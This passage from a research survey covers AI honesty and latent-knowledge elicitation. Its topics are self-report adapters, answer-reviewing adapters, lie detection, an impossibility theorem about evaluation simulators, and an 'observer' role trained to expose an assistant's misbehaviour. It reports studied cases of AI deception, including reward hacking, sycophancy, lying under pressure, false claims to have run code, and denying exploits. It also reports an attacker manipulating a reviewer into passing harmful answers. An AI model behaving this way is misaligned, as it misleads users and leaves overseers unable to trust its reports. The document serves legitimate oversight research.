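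They instead train an adapter for each model they want to examine, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They first find a direction v in the activations by taking the average difference between prompts from the fine-tuning data and ordinary prompts. Then they train the adapter on 37 general questions about the model's behaviour, none of which mentions the hidden one, with the loss

L = L_text + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S.

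L_text is the usual language-model loss on the opening words of a report. L_A is the average of max(0, η − cos(h, v)) over several layers, where h is a layer's activation and cos(h, v) measures how closely h points along v. Kutsyk and Zieliński set η to 0.2, so a layer with a cosine of 0.05 adds 0.15 before averaging, and one with a cosine of 0.3 adds nothing. L_A keeps the behaviour active inside the model while it answers.

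With L_A alone, a model that switches into French might reply in French instead of mentioning the habit. L_S prevents this by penalizing activations that move too far along a second direction, from describing a style towards performing it. Kutsyk and Zieliński found this direction by comparing 168 pairs of responses with the same content, such as one that mentions speaking a language and one written in it.

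The new adapters detected the hidden behaviour in all seven models and gave about half as many invented reports as the shared adapter. However, they require the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. The reports might also describe the data rather than the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue against this because the reports predicted broad misbehaviour not obvious from the data and matched whether the model had actually acquired the behaviour. The method still detects a difference that a known dataset produced, so it could not be used to find what a model learned in its original training.

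### An adapter that reviews a single answer

The adapters discussed so far describe a model's general habits. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an adapter to review individual answers. The model first answers with the adapter off. The developers then switch the adapter on and insert a marker and an instruction, such as a request to check the answer for flattery. With the adapter on, the model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". The developers delete this review before the conversation continues, so it never enters the main model's context.

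Such an adapter could learn to judge answers as an outside reader would, which would make it a human simulator. To reduce this risk, Dietz and colleagues gave the model each task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews with access to both sets of instructions and both answers, so it had evidence about why an answer was flattering that someone reading only the answer would lack. The full dataset has 28,321 examples on 11 topics.

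The main test used the model from the table above that exploits errors in a reward model. The errors are invented, so ordinary models have no information about them, and the model's developers had trained it to deny exploiting them. Half of the answers under review exploited one of the errors.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
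| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on only for the review, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Adapter on only for the review, trained on the test model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The rise from 0% to 96.6% is so large partly because the test model was trained to deny everything. Ordinary Llama is a more informative comparison, although its lower score may be partly due to its lack of practice at writing reviews. Stronger evidence is that many of the reviews named the invented errors, such as a preference for giving the populations of countries in brackets. None of these errors appeared in the adapter's training data, so the information must have come from the test model. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and report results for the best of two to four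 instructions.

The last two rows are closest to ARC's second head on frozen layers. When the adapter is on for the whole text, the model processes the conversation again and computes slightly different activations from those that produced the answer. When the adapter is on only for the review, the model reuses the original activations, which is faster but was less accurate.

To estimate how much a reviewer relies on knowledge of its own reasoning, Dietz and colleagues swapped the instructions attached to different answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when Gemma 3 12B was trained on its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it was trained on answers from Qwen3-14B. Gemma has no self-knowledge about Qwen's answers, so the researchers attribute the 4.5 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to self-knowledge. They call the estimate approximate because other factors may contribute.

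On Qwen3-14B, the adapter was also more accurate than probes, with 93.9% against 88.2% on familiar topics and 90.6% against 81.0% on new ones. But the adapter can be manipulated. An automated attacker trying to make the reviewer pass harmful answers succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about manipulation to the instruction protected Qwen3-32B through 50 attempts, but similar sentences did not protect Gemma 3 27B.

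### From behaviour to facts about the world

Dietz and colleagues found one topic, made-up statistics, on which their reviewer did very badly unless they trained it on that topic. They suggest that a model represents the fact that it is flattering someone, but may invent a number without representing it as false. Whether a number is true is a question about the world, so this failure is more directly relevant to ARC's problem than the reviewer's successes are.

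*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, covers five settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* counts 32 test models in the study. Training on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest replies from 27% to 65%. When models were asked separately whether their own statements were lies, their answers distinguished lies from honest statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. The researchers also tried to train a specially marked reply that would always be honest, but this worked no better than making the ordinary assistant more honest and adding the marking later.

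These results depend on what the test models believe. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) surveyed seven families of test models and found only limited evidence of such hidden beliefs in most of them. If the training also changed the model's belief, an honest model should repeat the false claim, and further training that restores the correct answer has not revealed a hidden belief.

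The gains from honesty training may also have other causes. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained models on either true or false labels, then tested them on unrelated tasks, including questions about topics censored in China. Both kinds of label changed the models in the same way. Without a control trained on false labels, researchers can't rule out that an improvement after honesty training comes from the format of the examples.

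Even a reliable answer to "Did you lie?" would leave some knowledge hidden. Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only a model's assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. The SmartVault's predictor, for example, asserts nothing about the diamond.

### The original outputs

General honesty training changes the assistant throughout, whereas the adapters leave the original outputs identical when they are off. This follows from how the adapters work, so the researchers did not need to measure it. Switching an adapter on creates a different model, which produces the report.

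| Design | When nobody asks for a report | During a report |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions | Training may have changed the answers | The same weights write the answer and the report |
| General honesty training | Training changes the answers on purpose | The same weights write the answer and the report |
| Introspection adapters, and adapters for weight changes | Identical | The adapter changes every reply |
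| Task-specific adapters | Identical | The adapter deliberately activates the hidden behaviour |
| Split personality training | Identical | The adapter writes a review of an answer that is already complete |

Goel and colleagues warn that an adapter could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. The main tests of these adapters score only the reports, so they do not show how well a model does its original job with the adapter on. This matters little for split personality training, in which the job is finished before the adapter comes on, or for an auditor who examines a model once. But a SmartVault that checks every plan would need a report for each forecast, and an adapter that has to reread everything would slow the search.

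### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

All these designs would have a clear advantage over a separate decoder if a model had better access to its own computation than any other model could have. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training several models to explain the same target. The target stayed fixed, so "explaining itself" here means that a fine-tuned copy explained the original. They used three tasks:

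- Describe the kind of text that activates a given direction inside the target.
- Predict how the target's answer will change if an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the matching one from "Paris is the capital of".
- Predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question will change without a hint such as "Hint: B".

On the first task, Li and colleagues measured how well descriptions predicted the real activations of Llama 3.1 8B. On activations from ordinary text, the model's own descriptions scored 49.7 out of 100, Qwen3-8B's scored 21.1, and those of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8 at best. Llama 3.1 8B also needed fewer examples than Qwen to learn to describe its own activations. On a different measure, it reached 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score with the same share.

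The older Llama 3 8B scored 49.3, almost as high as the target. Having similar activations therefore seems to matter more than being the same model. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only 12.6 until Li and colleagues trained a conversion from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's.

The next table shows how often each explainer's prediction was completely right on the other two tasks:

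| Task | Target | Llama 3.1 8B explains | Qwen3-8B explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an activation | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Replace an activation | Qwen | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| Remove a hint | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Remove a hint | Qwen | 14.6% | 62.7% |

Each target model was its own best explainer on the activation-replacement task, but on the hint-removal task Qwen explained Llama much better than Llama did. Li and colleagues note that each explainer still did better on itself than on the other model, and suggest that Llama was simply bad at this task. That may be so, but Qwen is still the better source on how hints affect Llama.

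Reading the activations accounts for only part of the advantage on the second task. When Li and colleagues withheld the replacement activation from the explainer, Qwen still predicted its own answers correctly 59.9% of the time and Llama 45.2%. Each still did better than the other model did with the activation. A copy of the target has the same knowledge and tends to make the same guesses, so it can often predict the target's answer by producing its own.

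## The impossibility result of June 2026 and its assumptions

None of the designs described so far comes with a proof that its answers will be honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues proved in June 2026 that one class of training methods cannot be guaranteed to produce honest answers. These methods reward an AI for its answers and have no known tendency to produce one AI that earns full reward rather than another. Much of ARC's work concerns methods outside this class, so the result is narrower than the paper's title implies.

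### A weather reporter drawn as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These resemble the Bayes nets that ARC used, but have three kinds of node. A chance node represents something that happens in the world, a decision node represents something an agent chooses, and a utility node represents the reward the agent receives. Arrows into a chance node show what its probabilities depend on, as in a Bayes net. Arrows into a decision node come from the variables the agent observes before choosing, and arrows into a utility node come from the variables the reward depends on. The diagram gives probabilities for everything except the decisions, which follow the agent's policy.

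One example in the paper is an AI weather reporter that has to say whether the sun is shining, although its developers never observe the sun. In a small version, the developers work in a windowless room and rely on an outdoor light sensor next to a lamp. The AI can see the sky, the lamp and the sensor.

| Node | Kind | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Chance | None |
| Lamp | Chance | None |
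| Sensor | Chance | Sun, lamp |
| Developers' verdict | Chance | Sensor |
| AI's answer | Decision | Sun, lamp, sensor |
| Reward | Utility | AI's answer, developers' verdict |

No arrow runs from the sun to the reward, because the developers can base the reward only on what they observe. They reward the answer "sunny" whenever the sensor is bright, whether the light comes from the sun or the lamp. If the lamp stays off throughout training, the feedback is always correct, but it still doesn't depend directly on the sun.

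### Beliefs, honest answers and training strategies

Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a second diagram alongside the true one. Both diagrams contain the same variables, and every question refers to one of them. The agent is never wrong about what it observes, but it may be wrong about how the variables depend on one another. If it observes o, its answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest when

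Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where Pr_A gives the probabilities in the agent's own diagram. The answer is truthful when Y really equals y. A football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen take bribes may overrule a correct call and still be honest.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty. Suppose the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each. If a correct answer earns 1, "sunny" has an expected reward of 0.6 and each alternative has 0.2. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are true if its observations make the right answer certain. One requirement is that the answer affects only the reward. This holds when people ask about recorded footage, but not when the answer determines what the vault does next.

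Economists can draw out private information, for example with auctions in which bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But these methods work only if the auctioneer hands over the object each time. An AI should also answer honestly when nobody checks or rewards the answer, so its training has to produce honesty that carries over to new situations.

A training strategy consists of a reward function and an algorithm. The reward function can use only variables that the developers observe. The algorithm runs the agent under various conditions and records the condition, the policy, the observed values and the reward. It uses these records and an initial agent to produce a trained agent. A condition is a change to some of the diagram's probabilities, such as someone leaving the lamp on. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for each condition.

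### The theorem and its proof

Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, which may be a person or any other mechanism that judges answers. Their impossibility theorem assumes the following:

- The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions. More precisely, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict is always the most probable truth.
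- The evaluator does make mistakes under at least one other condition.
- Training is indifferent between all agents that act optimally under every training condition. This means that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The conclusion is that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator answers with what the evaluator would believe. It is like a human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

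| Weather | Lamp | Sensor | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Off | Bright | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cloud | Off | Dark | Cloudy | Cloudy |
| Cloud | On | Bright | Cloudy | Sunny |

The proof compares the goal of naming the most probable weather with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. While the lamp is off, the same answers achieve both. An agent that understands the sun, the lamp and the sensor perfectly and matches the verdict under every condition earns full reward in training, so training could produce it. On a cloudy day with the lamp on, this agent answers "sunny" although it believes the sky is cloudy.

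Another theorem in the paper covers mistakes that the agent can predict. If the lamp is on during one cloudy day out of a thousand training days, the honest agent earns 999 and the evaluation simulator earns 1,000. Every agent that acts optimally in training is then dishonest. The proof relies on the result about capable agents, which requires good performance under a much wider range of conditions than this theorem's statement includes. The theorem doesn't contradict ARC's hope that training could tolerate a low error rate. It covers only optimal agents, and real training may well stop at an honest agent that earns 999.

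Whether a mistake is predictable depends on what the agent observes. If the sensor occasionally fails at random and the agent can't see its reading, the agent's best guess is still that the verdict will match the real weather. If the agent can see the reading, it can predict the mistake even when the cause is random. The SmartVault's predictor forecasts the footage that people will judge, so it could predict many of the mistakes that misleading footage causes.

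### What the theorem rules out

The assumption of indifference already contains much of the conclusion. Under this assumption, training could produce any agent that earns full reward, including a dishonest one if it exists. The proof shows that such a dishonest agent always exists when the other assumptions hold.

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly, saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This version omits the assumption of indifference. Without it, a strategy could use only behaviour and still produce an honest agent every time because of the network it starts from.

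The theorem rules out a guarantee under its assumptions, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. A method could produce honest reporters for every model anyone tries, and this wouldn't contradict the theorem. The table shows how the theorem applies to the kinds of training ARC considered.

| Training method | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| Rewards answers, with no known preference among agents that earn full reward | Yes |
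| Uses activations to decide which reporter is better | No, because the formal agents have no activations |
| Penalizes complexity or computation time | No, if the penalty separates the honest agent from the simulator |
| Relies on how gradient descent tends to generalize | Only while developers have no grounds to expect one agent rather than the other |

Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals, to provide feedback. They also call for studies of how honesty learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones, but they do not offer a solution. Christiano and colleagues gave their reporter the predictor's activations, and the direct translator and human simulator still had the same loss, so access to activations isn't enough by itself. Developers would have to use the activations to choose between the two reporters.

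Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a related limit on testing what an AI can do. Mahran represents each observer by the situations it cannot tell apart, and proves that an agent that makes finer distinctions than its evaluator can pass as an agent that doesn't. Pressing the agent harder does not solve this, though an evaluator that makes finer distinctions may. An additional monitor helps only if it separates cases that the existing monitors confuse. For the weather reporter, a probe would need to respond differently to sunlight and lamplight. A probe that detects only brightness would add nothing to what the sensor already detects.

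Penalties for complexity or computation time can remove the indifference, but in many of ARC's counterexamples they favour the wrong reporter because the model's concepts differ from people's. Friedl and colleagues assume there is no such difference. If the model already has a variable for the sun, an honest reporter can copy it. The theorem is therefore closer to a precise version of ARC's starting point in 2021, the tie between the two reporters, than to a general version of ARC's counterexamples.

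The definition of indifference also depends on what the developers know. If gradient descent always produced the honest agent but nobody had discovered this, training would still count as indifferent, and the theorem would still imply that it "may" produce the simulator. Better evidence about how gradient descent generalizes could therefore mean that the theorem no longer applies to a method, even if the method hasn't changed.

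*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers, contains a similar proof whose conclusion doesn't need the word "may". It compares two possible lists of correct answers that give the same feedback throughout training. With the same starting model and random choices, every training step is identical, so the final model is too. Where the lists disagree, that model's decision can't be correct under both.

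For the weather reporter, one list could define "sunny" as the sun shining, and the other as the sensor being bright. Any trained reporter must then be wrong under one of the lists. But the developers intend only the first meaning, so a method that reliably favoured it would succeed.

### The argument from logic

An earlier post on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI alignment, considers how a reporter could arrive at the intended meaning by treating the reporter as an interpretation in the logical sense, which assigns each word of a language to something in a chosen domain. Here the language is English and the domain is the predictor's network. Training searches for an assignment that makes all the labelled answers true, but many assignments may do this, including some that connect "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs.

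Suppose the weather reporter's network represents both the sun and the lamp. If the lamp is off throughout training, four meanings of "sunny" fit the labels:

| Meaning of "sunny" | Sun, lamp off | Cloud, lamp off | Sun, lamp on | Cloud, lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sun is shining | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The sun or the lamp is shining | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the sun is shining | Yes | No | No | No |
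| Exactly one of them is shining | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A reporter that uses any of these meanings translates the network's state and does not simulate a person, so a guarantee that the reporter translates would not be enough. A preference for simplicity might rule out the last two meanings, but it would not clearly favor one of the first two over the other.

The post also describes a reporter that first predicts the teacher's answer and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. The post argues that this is possible by citing Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. But the theorem doesn't show that a reporter could construct a suitable interpretation from a particular network's activations. It also doesn't support the post's prediction that gradient descent would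 favour such a reporter by default.

Friedl and colleagues assume that "sun" already refers to the right variable and prove that an agent may knowingly give the wrong answer. The post raises doubts about whether training can determine what "sun" refers to, even for a reporter that translates the network's internal state. Friedl and colleagues set aside this problem of mismatched concepts. The post contains no theorem about what training produces.

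As a remedy, the post proposes training the reporter on the judgments of interpretability experts, who would explain small parts of the network and then larger ones. The reporter would also follow the network's development so it could identify each concept when it first appears. The post compares this to how names work. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because people gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. A reporter trained this way would still copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

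### Using training data to fix the meaning

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to fix the meaning through the training data. Ward, a co-author of the impossibility paper, also worked on this one. The proposal is meant to create a preference for honest answers, which the theorem assumes is absent, though the paper is not a direct reply to the theorem.

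The predictor would estimate the probability of statements written in ordinary language. Its training data would mark each record as either an established fact, such as a direct measurement, or somebody's claim. "The developers reported sunshine" would be a record of a claim, while "the sun was shining" would be a separate statement whose truth is unknown. Whenever the system explains a claim, it would also have to estimate whether the claim is true. People could then ask whether the sun was shining instead of what somebody would say about it.

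This works only if the predictor gives "the sun was shining" its ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will be central to the best explanations of the data, and that the predictor will learn the intended meanings with enough data and computation. They argue that one fact can explain many claims, measurements and paraphrases, so a mistaken meaning should require a more complicated explanation of the data. In the weather reporter example, records from places without a lamp could help the predictor distinguish sunshine from a bright sensor reading. Bengio and colleagues propose testing these assumptions with pairs of questions, one about a fact and one about somebody's claim.

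They acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the network could contain beliefs that it cannot express as statements. Their predictor also would not start from a pre-trained language model, so it would replace an original model rather than reveal what that model knows.

Bengio accepts a weaker goal in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The system would answer "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that its confident answers would become trustworthy with enough data and computation, although it might answer "unknown" about things it knows. He considers this enough for safety because people can reject any plan the system does not confidently judge safe.

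Under ARC's specification, answering "unknown" about tampering that the model clearly knows about would still be a failure. In the worst case Bengio describes, the system is confident only about what people could establish themselves. The SmartVault would then have to reject any plan too complicated for people to assess, even one that would protect the diamond.

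## A separate answering role in the same weights (November 2026)

Training that rewards answers may work in practice even if nobody can guarantee that it will. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, from November 2026, applies such training to a design close to the one Christiano and colleagues specified. A single network still works as a chat assistant, but it also answers free-form questions about that assistant in a separate role, the observer, which is rewarded only for accuracy. The assistant's training has other aims, which can conflict with an honest account of what it did.

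### How the observer works

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each starting with a marker for the system, the user or the assistant. The researchers added two more markers, one for a query and one for the observer's answer. People can place a query anywhere in a conversation, such as after a user's message to ask what the assistant is about to do, or after a reply to ask what it did. The assistant never reads the query or the answer. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer reported that the claim was false.

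The observer is a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model. Dietz and colleagues turn their adapter off while the main model answers, whereas this one stays on in both the assistant and observer roles. The observer can therefore start from the same activations that produced a reply, but training it also changes the assistant.

### Training on answers that researchers can check

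Training begins with supervised learning on two kinds of question. For questions about future behaviour, the researchers collected five replies from the original assistant to the same prompt. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions about the replies, with instructions that each answer should fit at least four of the five. For one prompt, a school problem about two people rowing boats, the observer had to predict the assistant's opening phrase before the assistant replied.

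For questions about hidden traits, a system prompt told the assistant to adopt one of 500 traits, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. Haiku received the trait and wrote questions and answers about the assistant's reply, but the observer saw the conversation without the system prompt. In the museum educator example, a user asked the assistant to write only in lower case, and the observer had to say whether the assistant had complied and how it had framed its response.

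There were 24,950 examples of each kind of question, and some of the labels are wrong. In 15.2% of the trait examples, the answer quotes a passage of at least 25 characters that appears only in a different reply to the same prompt. The researchers kept these examples.

Reinforcement learning then teaches the observer to reason before it answers. In one task, the observer reads a conversation and a description of an edit to it, and predicts how often a certain behaviour will appear in replies to the edited version. The researchers run the original assistant n = 10 times on that version. If the behaviour appears k times and the observer predicted a rate of p, the reward is

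1 − (p − y)², where y = (k + ½)/(n + 1).

One user asked for a reply to a Spanish message meaning "do whatever you want", then added a paragraph about access to Google. The assistant treated the message as a greeting in three out of ten replies with that paragraph and two out of ten without it, which makes y about 0.23. A prediction of 20% would score 0.999, and one of 80% would score 0.67.

The other task is multiple choice. The wrong options describe replies that four other models gave to the same prompt, so general knowledge of how AI assistants behave is not enough to find the right one. Without such training, models' predictions about themselves seem to draw mostly on that general knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would show behaviours such as flattery or rule-breaking under various conditions. Even when a model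 saw the exact test items, its predictions correlated at only 0.24 with its measured behaviour. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' self-predictions did better, at 0.35.

In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer to a school mathematics problem in nine out of ten trials, but GPT-5.5 predicted that the statement would make no difference.

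### Labels that describe an earlier assistant

The training labels all come from the original assistant, before the adapter changes it. If the adapted assistant stopped opening its solutions with a phrase it used to favour, training on the old labels would still reward the observer for predicting that phrase. With enough drift, the observer would learn to describe the original assistant instead of the adapted one.

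To limit drift, the researchers alternate both stages of training with on-policy distillation. The model writes replies to ordinary prompts and is then trained to bring its probabilities on those replies closer to the original model's. Unlike Li and Hoiem's fixed recordings, this method corrects the model on text it now tends to write, even if the original would rarely have produced it.

Other experiments suggest that behavioural drift matters less if something keeps the model's behaviour near its starting point. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict what they had practised, but training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions could fit an earlier version of the model. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

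Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a penalty on behavioural change can reverse this. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. The loss was

L = −E[log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀ ‖ p)],

where e is the original model's correct explanation, q is the question, and p₀ and p are the original and current models' probabilities for an ordinary reply. The labels never changed. Yet where the two models behaved differently, the trained model's explanations sided with its own current behaviour in 79% of cases with hints, 82% of cases about moral judgments and 63% of cases about refusals. With λ = 0, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

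Guo and colleagues also varied the share of labels that agreed with the current model. The explanations tracked current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels agreed, but were poor for both models at 60% or below. Zeng and colleagues found no significant benefit from periodically recomputing labels with the current model. Slightly outdated labels therefore seem harmless, at least for narrow questions about the effect of an edit.

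Many of the observer's labels became outdated. The researchers took 120 training prompts, sampled five new replies to each from the adapted assistant, and checked the old answers against them. Only 70% of the answers about future behaviour and 34% of those about hidden traits still applied. The figure for traits probably overstates the drift, because each of those answers describes one particular reply, often in detail. Many might not have fitted a second reply from the original assistant either, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

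### Five tests

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data. The original assistant wrote all the transcripts, without visible reasoning.

| Test | Example | Source of the right answer | Items | Observer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user that not tipping on takeaway food is wrong | Replies to the same dilemma without the user's opinion | 1,500 | 0.863 |
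| Lies under harmful pressure | Changes its answer about a solvent after the user mentions a weapon | Answers to the same question without the weapon | 146 | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | Creates a file only to satisfy an impossible software test | GPT-5.5's judgment of the whole attempt | 40 | 0.985 |
| WeirdChat | Claims to be a human gamer in Singapore, or to have timed some code | AI judges applying written rules | 400 | 0.984 |
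| Value leakage | Estimates the number of spots on all giraffes when a donation depends on the figure | Many estimates with and without the donation | 262 | 0.890 |

An answer about the solvent counts as a "lie" if it differs from the answer the assistant gave in at least 12 of 15 neutral trials, even if that usual answer is wrong. This fits ARC's condition, which concerns what a model knows and allows the model to be mistaken.

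For the main results, each method had to answer immediately, and the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers as its score.

| Method | What produces the answer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The adapted network in its observer role | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training in the assistant role | The adapted network, answering in the first person | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | The assistant after training on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
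| External transcript monitor | GLM-5.3, a much larger model that reads only the text | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | A decoder that receives activations from every layer | 0.796 |
| Direct follow-up | The unmodified assistant | 0.776 |
| Observer training on another model | Inkling-Small, a larger model | 0.684 |
| Observer training on another model | Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model | 0.647 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.663 as Inkling-Small's best average.)

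The observer's lead over honesty training was largest on value leakage. With an added system prompt instruction to be completely honest, the honesty-trained assistant averaged 0.884. It did slightly better than the observer on sycophancy and lies under pressure, matched it on WeirdChat and did slightly worse on reward hacking. On value leakage it scored 0.767, compared with the observer's 0.890. The questions in that test are about how a change to the prompt would shift the assistant's estimates, and the observer had practised predicting the assistant's behaviour.

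The separate role did better than the assistant role on every test, but the two training runs were not identical. The assistant version skipped a short round of training on answers in the tagged format that the tests use, and its reinforcement learning included no multiple-choice questions or distillation. These differences may account for some of the 0.03 gap.

### What sharing weights contributes

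Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super learned from the same descriptions of Qwen and did much worse than the observer. The researchers take this as evidence that access to the assistant's own weights helps. It probably does, but the gap of more than 0.2 exaggerates how much. On WeirdChat, the false claims are visible in the text, and GLM-5.3 detected them almost perfectly without special training, while Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super scored between 0.52 and 0.63. Lack of access to Qwen's weights can't explain why these two models failed to recognize a chatbot's claim to be human, so something about their training, or about the way they received the new roles, must have worked badly.

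Sharing weights can also help the observer without it reading any internal states, because a near-copy of the assistant tends to make the same judgments. To detect sycophancy, the observer could judge the dilemma itself and compare its verdict with the one in the transcript. The same method would work for the solvent. The researchers acknowledge that the observer may only be modelling the assistant's behaviour, and suggest testing this by changing the assistant's internal states directly.

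Evidence from other training methods is mixed. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to predict their own behaviour and found no consistent advantage over models that learned to predict another model's. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Guo and colleagues found more direct signs of a connection between a model's answers and its explanations. They trained a model with a penalty for changing its behaviour, then copied activations from one run of the model into another. The changes that altered its answer also tended to alter its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty.

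The activation oracle, an external method, did better than the observer on multiple-choice questions about a reply that the assistant had yet to write. The oracle answered 71% correctly, the observer 63%, and the assistant itself, when asked directly, 58%. The oracle's training had included predicting such replies, which may explain its lead.

### Why reasoning did not help

When the observer reasons before answering, it ends by stating a percentage, which the researchers use as its score. During reinforcement learning, its mean AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.823, and the average length of its reasoning grew from 600 to 1,700 tokens. The final AUROC is about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822 but well below the 0.907 that the observer reached when it answered immediately.

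The researchers suspect that the answer format is the cause. Suppose the observer internally gives a lie a 0.93 probability of being a lie and an honest reply 0.88. This ranks the pair correctly, but if the observer reports both as "90%", the pair is tied and earns only half credit. However, GLM-5.3 also had to state a percentage, and its score fell only from 0.828 to 0.822. The format can be the main cause only if reasoning helped GLM-5.3 enough to make up for the same loss of detail. The observer may instead need better training in reasoning about what the assistant has already done, because both reinforcement learning tasks ask for predictions.

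### How much the assistant changed

On standard tests, the adapted assistant performs about as well as the original:

| Test | Without reasoning, before and after | With reasoning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 66.8% → 64.1% | 86.0% → 86.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 77.3% → 82.8% | 87.4% → 85.9% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 76.7% → 73.3% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
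| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 76.7% → 76.7% | 93.3% → 93.3% |
| IFEval, whole prompts (following instructions) | 85.1% → 85.4% | 85.3% → 84.6% |
| IFEval, single instructions | 90.2% → 90.4% | 89.5% → 94.5% |

Most of these differences could be chance. AIME has only 30 problems, so a change of 3.3 points is one problem. But the fall of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro is too large to be chance if the researchers used all of its roughly 12,000 questions.

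The replies changed more. On the resampled training prompts, the median length fell from 178 words to 140 for questions about future behaviour, and from 462 to 314 for hidden traits. Some replies shrank to a bare answer. The overall rate of misbehaviour stayed similar or fell slightly, but the individual cases changed. Under harmful pressure, the original assistant lied on 46 of 4,157 question-and-context pairs and the adapted one on 37. The adapted assistant lied on 29 different questions, and the original had answered 14 of those honestly or without a clear lie.

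The adapted assistant also became easier to monitor. The researchers collected new transcripts from it and repeated the five tests. Every other method improved on average:

| Method | Original assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct follow-up | 0.776 | 0.892 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 | 0.849 |
| External transcript monitor | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 |

The researchers offer three explanations. The assistant's replies may reveal more, the skill of describing the assistant may carry over from the observer role to the assistant role, or training may make the activations easier to decode. GLM-5.3 reads only the text and gained least, which suggests that more revealing replies are not the main cause. On sycophancy alone, though, its score rose from 0.697 to 0.799, so those replies probably did become easier to judge. The activation oracle's score rose from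 0.638 to 0.829 on the same test. Honesty training left the oracle's score almost unchanged, so observer training appears to change the assistant internally in a way that honesty training does not.

These improvements are welcome, but they are also evidence that the assistant has changed. Answering a user who asks "Did you really run that code?" is part of the assistant's original job, and the adapted assistant does it differently. Its benchmark scores don't reflect this change. The adapted assistant therefore preserves the original behaviour only in the loose sense that it performs similarly.

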